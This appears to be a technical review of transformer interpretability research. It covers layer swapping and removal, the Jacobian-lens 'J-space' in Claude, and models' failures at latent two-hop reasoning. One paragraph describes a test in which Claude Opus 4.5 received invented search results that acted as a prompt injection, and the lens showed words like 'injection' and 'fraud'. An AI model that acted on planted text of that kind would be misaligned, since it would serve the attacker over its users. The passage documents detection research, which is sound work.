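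Other studies report the loss, usually as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) rearranged the layers of Llama 2 7B in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, and Garcia (2026) removed layers from two newer models in *No Free Swap*. The studies used different texts, so the figures in the table can be compared only within a model.

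| Model | Change | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Layers 15–25 in random order | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Layers 17–27 all in parallel | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Layers 4–29 in parallel pairs | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 25 removed | 8.31 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 10, 11 and 25 removed | 8.31 | 10.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17 removed | 12.09 | 12.42 |
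| Qwen3-8B | Layers 15, 17 and 20 removed | 12.09 | 13.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 6 removed | 12.09 | 21.07 |

These losses are real but small compared with the 99% error of the stitched AlexNet without a connector. Lad and colleagues report that models from several families kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token after one layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

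The large loss from removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B fits a finding in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026). Skipping or repeating a block of layers that crossed layer 6 of the same model made its accuracy on exam-style questions collapse. Skipping layers after layer 25 made little difference, and repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy. The boundaries matched the points where the layers' predictions changed most. Nothing in the architecture marks layer 6 as special, so training must have produced that boundary.

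### Layers that tolerate a swap because they ignore each other

There is another reason why a swap might do little harm. Let layers $i$ and $j$ add $g_i(x)$ and $g_j(x)$ to a stream $x$. Running $i$ first gives $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x + g_i(x))$, and running $j$ first gives the same expression with the letters exchanged. The difference between the two results is

$$\big[g_j(x + g_i(x)) - g_j(x)\big] - \big[g_i(x + g_j(x)) - g_i(x)\big].$$

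The first bracket is the effect of layer $i$'s output on layer $j$, and the second is the reverse. If neither layer uses the other's output, both brackets are zero and the order doesn't matter. Garcia uses a similar argument to explain why layers that can swap places are often safe to remove. A harmless swap may therefore mean that neither layer reads the other's output.

This seems to explain a good part of the tolerance in later layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on ten maths problems, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those contributions little and barely affected how the model processed later tokens. Yet these layers mattered as much to the current prediction as earlier ones. They seem to work mostly independently, each reading what the first half left in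 the stream and adjusting the scores for the next token.

In the second half of the network, many layers write in the shared format, but the unembedding is its main reader. Pope's argument needs components that read one another. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 of Llama 2 7B does little harm, but almost all of those layers are in the second half, so the result may have little bearing on his argument. Running layers 4 to 29 in pairs covers more of the first half, but it cuts each layer off from only one neighbour.

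Performance drops more on tasks that depend on intermediate results. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, it fell fastest on maths problems and science exam questions. With some middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 times 3 as 50.50. Layers that use partial results from earlier layers need to run in order, as the two heads in the induction example do. If the second head ran first, it would read only zeros where it needed the previous token.

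### How much of this training had to produce

The shared channel comes from the architecture. Engineers introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, to let gradients reach the early layers of deep networks. Calvo González and colleagues note that earlier research had found that image networks with these connections also tolerate having their layers reordered. Sun and colleagues point out that without residual connections, nothing encourages a network's layers to use a common representation. The robustness of transformers therefore can't show that layers trained together would develop a shared channel if the designers hadn't supplied one.

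Training still determines the format that layers use in the residual stream, and this format varies across layers. It changes after the embeddings, drifts with depth, and in Qwen3-8B changes sharply at layer 6. This counts against the strong claim, because the layers don't share one format even though they all read and write the same vector.

Designers can require more compatibility between layers. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, trained a language model that chooses the order of its layers as it runs and uses different orders for different languages and scripts. It performed competitively with fixed-order models. A layer in such a model doesn't always have the same neighbours, which should make it harder for neighbouring layers to maintain representations that only they can read. But this pressure towards shared representations again comes from the design,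 and those representations could still consist of quantities that no person would recognize.

Sun and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on transformers trained without residual connections. Such models perform worse to begin with, which would complicate the comparison. If they still worked with their layers reordered, that would be much better evidence that training leads components to a shared format.

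## The J-space in Claude: a small set of representations that many parts use

The layers of a transformer all write to one channel, but they don't use one format throughout. They could still share a format for results that many components need and encode the rest in other ways. Global workspace theory proposes something similar for the human brain. It holds that the brain consists largely of specialized processors, for tasks such as seeing, moving and parsing sentences, which run in parallel and mostly in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. A person can talk about that information, keep it in mind and reason with it, while the processors handle everything else automatically and outside awareness.

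Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The argument from learning together depends on whether training produced a format that many components read and write. It doesn't depend on whether Claude has experiences, and the researchers take no position on that question.

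### A lens for words the model might produce

Experimenters usually find out what a person is conscious of by asking, so Gurnee and colleagues started with representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at a middle layer affects what the model goes on to write. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the stream at layer $l$ and token position $t$. A nudge to it shifts the stream at the last layer, both at $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For very small nudges, the shift is the nudge multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts, and used the result as a translator:

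$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(J_l h_l).$$

If $J_l$ leaves the stream unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Both lenses rank every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. On average, a nudge in this direction raises the token's score, now or later, more than a nudge of the same size in any other direction.

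Averaging over many texts separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every text, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 in the one text in a hundred about how many legs the animal has. In that text alone, the direction seems to mean "eight". Averaged over all the texts, the nudge raises "spider" by 1 and "eight" by only 0.03, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

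The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it tended to show the answer instead of that step. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens learns to predict what the last layer will probably contain given what the model is thinking about now, such as basketball, so it picks up whatever the model usually works out next. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

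The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. An activation's J-space part is the nearest such combination, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

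In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, the lens returns mostly noise in the first third of the network. It then returns coherent words until shortly before the end, where it switches to the next token. In the layers with coherent words, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. They explain at most 10% more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions would.

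### One swap, several questions

To test whether several components use the same J-lens vector, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for different facts about one country, such as France's capital, main language and continent. They then swapped the strengths of the "France" and "China" vectors in the residual stream across a band of middle layers, in the same way for every prompt.

Some made-up vectors show what the exchange does. Let "France" be $(1,0,0)$ and "China" $(1,1,0)$, and let the activation be

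$$(5,1,7) = 4\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(1,1,0) + (0,0,7).$$

Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives $(5,4,7)$. The last number, which belongs to neither country, stays the same. Doubling the change gives $(5,7,7)$, in which "China" has strength 7 and "France" has strength −2.

After the swap, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with other countries and with months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The correct answer for the new concept was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change.

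Most failures occurred where the original concept's vector was only weakly active before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the model uses private codes for these concepts.

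The swap shows that the same direction works for several questions, but not how many components read it. There may be fewer readers than questions. Nanda describes how models recall facts about the basketball player Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", the model looks up many of its stored facts about him, including his sport and the city of Chicago, before the text shows which one is needed. If the model handles countries the same way, a single look-up could read "China" and write out the capital, language and continent for later layers to select from. All three changed answers would then come from one reader.

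### Comparing the J-space with the rest of a representation

A concept's representation usually extends well beyond its J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two parts and tested each on its own.

In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. The researchers computed a vector for each item by recording the activations just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [item]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, which was the best-fitting combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping in another item counted as a success if that item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

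In another test, the model had to infer a concept that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it normally answers 8, but replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. For 90 such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for the unmentioned concept from other prompts that implied it, and split the vector in the same way. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the new answer ranked first.

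| What the researchers swapped | Model names the new item | Model answers for the new intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming test is the weaker evidence. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so these directions would be expected to control which word the model produces. The researchers also rescaled every change in that test to the same size. A part with 6.5% of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made the J-space part nearly four times larger relative to the remainder. The 59% therefore reflects the J-space part's effect relative to its size, and overstates how much it contributes in ordinary use.

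The two-step test is more convincing because the model never says "spider", yet some component must use the concept to get the number of legs. Swapping the part outside the J-space worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. Most of that part's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers writing the concept into the J-space.

Swaps of an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "eight". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer, and it counts against the possibility that swapping "spider" works only because its vector already contains some of the vector for "eight". The lens also showed the result of each step in the right order when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking first, followed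 by 42 and then 49.

### How strongly other components respond

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs in the model's weights that components are set up to read and pass on J-lens vectors. They fed single directions into the feed-forward part of the next layer and compared the length of its output with the typical length for random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{FeedForward}_{l+1}(v) \rVert}{\text{median}_r\, \lVert \text{FeedForward}_{l+1}(r) \rVert}.$$

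The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle of the network, and fell again towards the end. The directions that individual neurons write to the stream had a gain near 1 throughout.

This measure is limited because a real activation contains much more than one direction, and the rest can change how the neurons respond. A long output could also come from only a few neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues checked the connections to individual neurons. They found that directions close to the J-space connect to neurons more strongly and more broadly than other directions do.

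They also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors to later tokens. A head scored well if it strengthened these vectors more than random directions and kept them distinct, so that its copy of the "France" vector was closer to the original than to any other word's vector. They called the top-scoring 1% of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads".

As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which kept their lengths and the angles between them, and searched for the heads that best copied the rotated set. These scored much lower than the heads that best copied the original vectors, so the original heads are tuned to the particular code that this model learned. A rotated code would work just as well if every part that reads it were rotated to match, as in the earlier two-number example.

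The effect of switching off the broadcast heads supports this interpretation. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off random heads from the same layers. In another experiment, they added a concept's J-lens vector to the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the broadcast heads working and 9% without them. Switching off the broadcast heads changed the most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

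In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, suggest that the broad influence of J-lens vectors is partly a result of how the researchers chose them. The lens is likely to pick out directions that can have large effects inside the network. The vectors could have little else in common and influence other components through separate mechanisms. The broadcast heads are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

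This objection is more serious for the claim that Claude has a workspace than for the argument from learning together, which doesn't require one unified system. It would be enough for each concept to have its own direction, provided that several components read that direction.

### What doesn't pass through the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by one of several tasks. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" on the tokens of the question.

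| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with one French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

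The pattern held across eight passages. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every kind of task, but only the answers in the first four rows depended on it. The components that continued the text must have taken the language from somewhere else, possibly from the passage itself, since the researchers changed only the question's tokens. But the components that named the author also had access to the unchanged passage, and their answers still changed with the swap.

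The other example was line length. A model that continues a text with lines of roughly equal width has to track the number of characters in each line to break the next one in the right place. The model did this well across eleven passages, even though almost no numbers appeared in the lens.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long the lines of one such text were, numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same swap did not move the line breaks, but this adds little, because the J-space held no numbers to swap while the model was placing the breaks. It matters more that the model placed them correctly without a count there. It must have had the count in another code, which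 some component could translate into the J-space when a question required it.

Neither experiment shows which other components can read these other representations of language and length. The count might be in a format that only the components responsible for line breaks can use, which would be evidence against the strong claim, or it might equally be in a format that many components use for routine work on the text. To find out, researchers would have to trace which components read the count, as they did for the J-lens vectors.

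The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage. It did much more harm to translation, summarizing and decoding simple ciphers, with Sonnet 4.5 falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

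Most of the variance in the activations therefore lies outside the J-space, and so do many of the computations that the model needs for ordinary text. But the small part inside the J-space has large effects, so variance is a poor guide to importance. This split between the J-space and the rest fits Nanda's expectations. He thinks that a concept which many circuits produce and read should have a consistent direction, but that a concept passed between only two circuits may not use that direction.

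### How much of it people can read

Every J-lens vector corresponds to a token, often a whole word, which makes the J-space readable to people. This readability is partly a result of the method, because Gurnee and colleagues searched for directions that dispose a model to produce tokens, and tokens are pieces of text that people wrote. If many components used a concept that had no token, the concept would have no J-lens vector of its own. The J-space therefore doesn't prove that a format shared by many components is also readable to people. Gurnee and colleagues also found that these directions carry steps of reasoning that the model never puts into words, which the method did not guarantee.

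The paper's comparison with sparse autoencoders suggests that the lens misses part of the shared format. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations, using only a few directions at a time from a large set it has learned. These directions don't have to correspond to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the directions by how sharply the lens's output for each one concentrated on a few words, and measured their gain.

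The directions with the sharpest output had the highest gain, and in the early part of the middle band their gain was higher than that of the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that some of these directions match the real workspace more closely than J-lens vectors do. Only a small fraction of the autoencoder's directions aligned with the J-space. The rest mostly represented syntax and other low-level features of the text.

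Butlin and colleagues give examples of how a model's concepts might not match its tokens one to one. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token, while the model might need only one concept for all three. It might also have separate concepts for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, with no token for either. A person could easily understand these two concepts, so a concept that the lens misses isn't necessarily alien.

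The vocabulary of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, includes many Chinese tokens that each express more than an English token usually does. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the J-space when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might belong to a poem. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at recognizing puns and continuing rhymes. The results are preliminary, and pushing activations can damage a model in other ways. Nanda suspects that English-speaking models have similar representations that the lens can't show because no single English token expresses them.

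The words the lens shows still need interpretation. After Claude read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Together these words indicate a topic, and someone who took them one by one would wrongly conclude that the model had read about submarines. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so it can't distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. Gurnee and colleagues could make no sense of the top words at some positions. They don't know whether these were noise, concepts that have no token of their own, or meaningful content they failed to recognize.

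Even so, people can learn things from the lens that they would not have guessed. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, and it didn't mention them in its reply. While it read the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text planted in its input. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of this explanation when he first read the exchange. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

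He also suggests why a shared format might line up with words. On each text, training may strengthen a somewhat arbitrary direction for a concept. If these directions lean even slightly, on average, towards the one that makes the model produce the corresponding word, that lean adds up over many texts while the other differences cancel out.

This would fill a gap in the argument from learning together, which explains why components might come to share a code but not why people could read it. In Nanda's account, people can read it because the output layer has to produce human text. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the J-space consists of words because a language model can act only by producing them, and they predict that models that also generate images could develop a J-space with a visual part. If they're right, the parts of a network that predicts how proteins fold could share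 a format equally well without any pressure for it to match human vocabulary.

### Criticism from neuroscience and attempts at replication

The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, consider the paper a landmark in consciousness research. But they also list ways the J-space differs from what their theory describes.

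When a faint image becomes visible to a person, activity in the brain jumps to a strong, widespread state instead of growing in proportion to the image's strength. This jump is called ignition. An early draft of the paper had not shown anything like it in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input embeddings. In the early layers, the activations followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that the model's processing changes at about the depth where the lens starts to return coherent words.

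Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts were too many, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. Many of the 25 vectors probably describe different aspects of the same idea. With such a small limit, most of what a model represents could not be in the J-space at once, even if a shared format would be useful.

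The J-space differs from the brain's workspace in two ways because of the transformer's architecture. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of connections, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The theory also predicts specialized workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else in the stream.

Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short texts to calculate the lens. The results were mixed:

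- **Naming a chosen item:** swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- **Keeping a concept in mind while copying unrelated text:** the concept appeared in the lens with moderate success.
- **Division into early, middle and late layers:** the boundaries were less clear than in Claude, and the middle seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.
- **Words in other languages:** both the readings and the swaps worked.
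- **Misspelled words:** the team reproduced the result.
- **Planning a rhyme and doing arithmetic:** neither result could be reproduced.
- **Two-step questions:** swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a space for intermediate results and considers the core claims replicated. He thinks the failures may come from his team's mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. He suspects that his two-step questions were too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, the model may get from champagne to Paris by combining a general sense of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without first working out the country.

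This may be right, but the two-step swaps were also the best evidence that Claude uses the J-space for more than choosing words. Until someone repeats them successfully on an open model with harder questions, that claim depends mostly on Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" reached the top of the ranking at layers 22 to 24 out of 34, while the logit lens began to show "spider" only after layer 26. The lens can recover an unspoken concept in a small model too. Testing whether Gemma uses the concept to reach its answer would require a swap like the one that replaced "spider" with "ant".

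## Two-step questions: when one part of a model cannot use what another part knows

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer because a later component used what an earlier one had computed. But language models that have learned both facts a question requires often can't combine them unless they first write one down. If training forced components to represent information in a form that the others can use, such failures should be rare.

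### Following two lookups through the layers

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tests six models from the Llama and Pythia families on a set of 82,020 questions of this kind. The paper excludes any question that a model could answer with part of it missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model might associate the song directly with Ono. It compares questions that a model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

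To find out when a model had identified Lennon, the researchers copied its activation at the word "Imagine" into a different prompt that led the model to describe what the activation represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the activation contained the middle answer. They found the middle answer this way for 41% to 78% of the failed questions, depending on the model, so in those cases the model had completed the first lookup.

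Biran and colleagues suspect that the middle answer often comes too late. A model stores many of its facts in the feed-forward parts of particular layers. If layer 10 holds the fact about Lennon's marriage, but the model identifies Lennon only at layer 15, it has already passed the layer where it could have looked up his spouse. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the middle answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But the gap was about two layers or less in the other five models, and in two of them the middle answer appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

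A second experiment, called back-patching, gives better evidence:

1. Run the model on the question and record the activation of one token at a late layer.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and put the recorded activation in place of that token's activation at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the late result passes through the earlier layers.

At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. A 32-layer model has almost 500 possible choices, so these figures are the share of failures that someone could repair if they knew in advance which layers to use.

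The early layers used the late activation without a connector to translate it, whereas the stitched image networks had failed without one. A successful back-patch therefore suggests that the information was in the right format but in the wrong place. This explanation fits some of the repairs less well. At the word "Imagine", back-patching worked best with activations from the lower layers, where it may mainly have given the model a second attempt at finding Lennon. At the last word of the question, it worked best from upper layers to lower ones, which fits the idea that it moved a late result to the layers where the model could retrieve the facts it needed.

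*Back Attention* (2025) also supports the timing explanation. In the failed cases it describes, the last position picked up information about the middle answer at layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 to find the final answer. The model then tended to give the middle answer instead.

However, models may not always work through the two steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer can often be decoded at an earlier layer than the first middle answer, and that this happens more often in questions with more steps. The model may have reached the final answer in another way, or the decoding method may have missed an earlier trace of the middle answer. Either way, the layer at which a researcher can first decode an answer does not reliably show when the model uses it.

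### Facts that a model can state but not combine

Researchers can't be sure how a model learned about Lennon. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore taught models pairs of facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

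All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They could usually combine the facts from the 243 pairs when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Timing alone doesn't explain this. If training stored each fact in a random layer, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the layers above them on the second facts. The model still performed close to chance, although this training made it worse at recalling single facts.

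Their tentative explanation is a mismatch of formats. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training favors a representation that makes the output layer produce "Hay". The lookup for birthplaces learns from texts in which "Hay" appears in the input, and it may need a different representation.

Suppose the output layer recognizes Hay with the weights $(1,0)$ and the birthplace lookup uses the weights $(0,1)$. The first lookup learns to write $(1,0)$:

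| How Hay reaches the reader | Activations | Output layer reads | Birthplace lookup reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the result of the first lookup | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| As a word in the text | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The model can output "Hay" but can't use the same activations to find Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the name then comes back as input in a form the birthplace lookup can use. Such a mismatch could survive training because the birthplace lookup doesn't affect the answer while the model learns about Russ's marriage, so nothing pushes the first lookup to produce that form.

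Models did better when one of the two facts was already familiar. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as their favourite programming languages, and then asked two-step questions that combined these with facts about the real languages and other real things. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps, compared with about 65% of the questions about the real things alone. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this result and did not explain it.

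A possible explanation comes from work on "identity bridges", which are training examples whose input and output are the same entity. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two-step lookup requires such examples. These examples lead the model to represent the first entity much like the middle one, so what it learned about the middle entity also applies to the first. Without them, the two representations stay nearly at right angles and the model fails, even though it has learned every individual fact. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that large language models acquire such links during their original training. A real programming language appears in many roles in that training, while Hay appears only in a handful of facts. This explanation fits the argument that many readers favour a shared format,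 but nobody has shown that it accounts for the 20%.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests the mismatch more directly. It studies models that have learned a new fact in place of an old one, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The models state the new fact correctly, but their answers to two-step questions still follow from the old one. The experiment replaced the activation for the middle answer with the one that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in the sentence "This is about ...". This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on 213 questions from 21–28%, depending on how it had learned the new fact, to 54–55%. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

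The second lookup was therefore intact and still had enough layers to work in. The experiment alone can't establish whether the new country was present in an unsuitable form or hardly present at all, because the replacement changed both the content and the form of the activation. Either way, the output layer had access to a fact that the second lookup could not use.

### What very long training adds

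Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They set aside 5% of the facts, which appeared in the training data only individually. They generated combined facts from the other 38,000 and included a random selection of these in the training data.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all its training data, but it got no more than 9.2% of new combinations right. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

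Wang and colleagues explain the delay by the number of facts that each solution has to store. In one experiment, the training data contained 7.2 combined facts for every single fact. A model that memorizes everything must store

$$38{,}000 + 7.2 \times 38{,}000 = 311{,}600$$

facts. A model that performs two lookups needs one copy of the single facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, or at most 76,000. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but training also included weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Increasing the weight decay made grokking faster, and so did raising the share of combined facts. With 18 for every single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training data.

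The activations showed that the lower layers put the middle answer in layer 5 and the upper layers used it for the second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also identifies layer 5 as the transition between the two lookups in the model it studies.

Even after 2 million training steps, the model never learned to combine the 5% of facts it had seen only on their own. Layer 5 contained the right middle answer for these questions too, but the upper layers had stored only the facts needed for second steps during training. The rest were available only in the lower layers. The problem seems to be where the facts were stored rather than how the entities were represented, because the same entities also appeared in other combinations, where the upper layers could presumably read them.

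Two further experiments support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, the model slowly learned to combine the held-out facts. An ordinary transformer also succeeded on held-out facts when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts.

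### How well recent models do

Large language models have improved at two-step questions, but a right answer doesn't always involve two lookups. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name near "United States" many times, and could answer from that association without first recalling the year.

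In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tried to avoid such shortcuts by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, which gave the models extra tokens to process but no new information.

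| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with extra tokens | Three steps | Three steps, with extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The figures for Gemini are less certain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, and estimated slightly under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

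Even the best result shows a large gap between knowing facts and combining them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly but did worse than Opus 4 on the combined questions. The benefit of the extra tokens also complicates the timing explanation, because they can't carry a late result back to an earlier layer. Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers or across to later tokens. The extra tokens may give the model more chances to find the middle answer early enough, or help in some other way.

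### Learning the same function twice

Wang and colleagues' model needed two copies of a fact to use it at two depths. An older study found similar duplication in networks that had no such need. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
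2. Give each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero.
3. Train only the switches, on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight they keep.
4. Test the remaining network on each part of the task. Then reverse all the switches and test again.

Because the switches can't change the size of a weight, they can only select from what the network has already learned.

In one test, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers. It used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in its middle layers, so it had specialized to some extent. In another test, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The pairs had separate inputs and outputs but required the same operation, and Csordás and colleagues presented one pair at a time, so a single set of weights could have handled both. The table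 gives the accuracy of an ordinary feedforward network.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those selected for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% |

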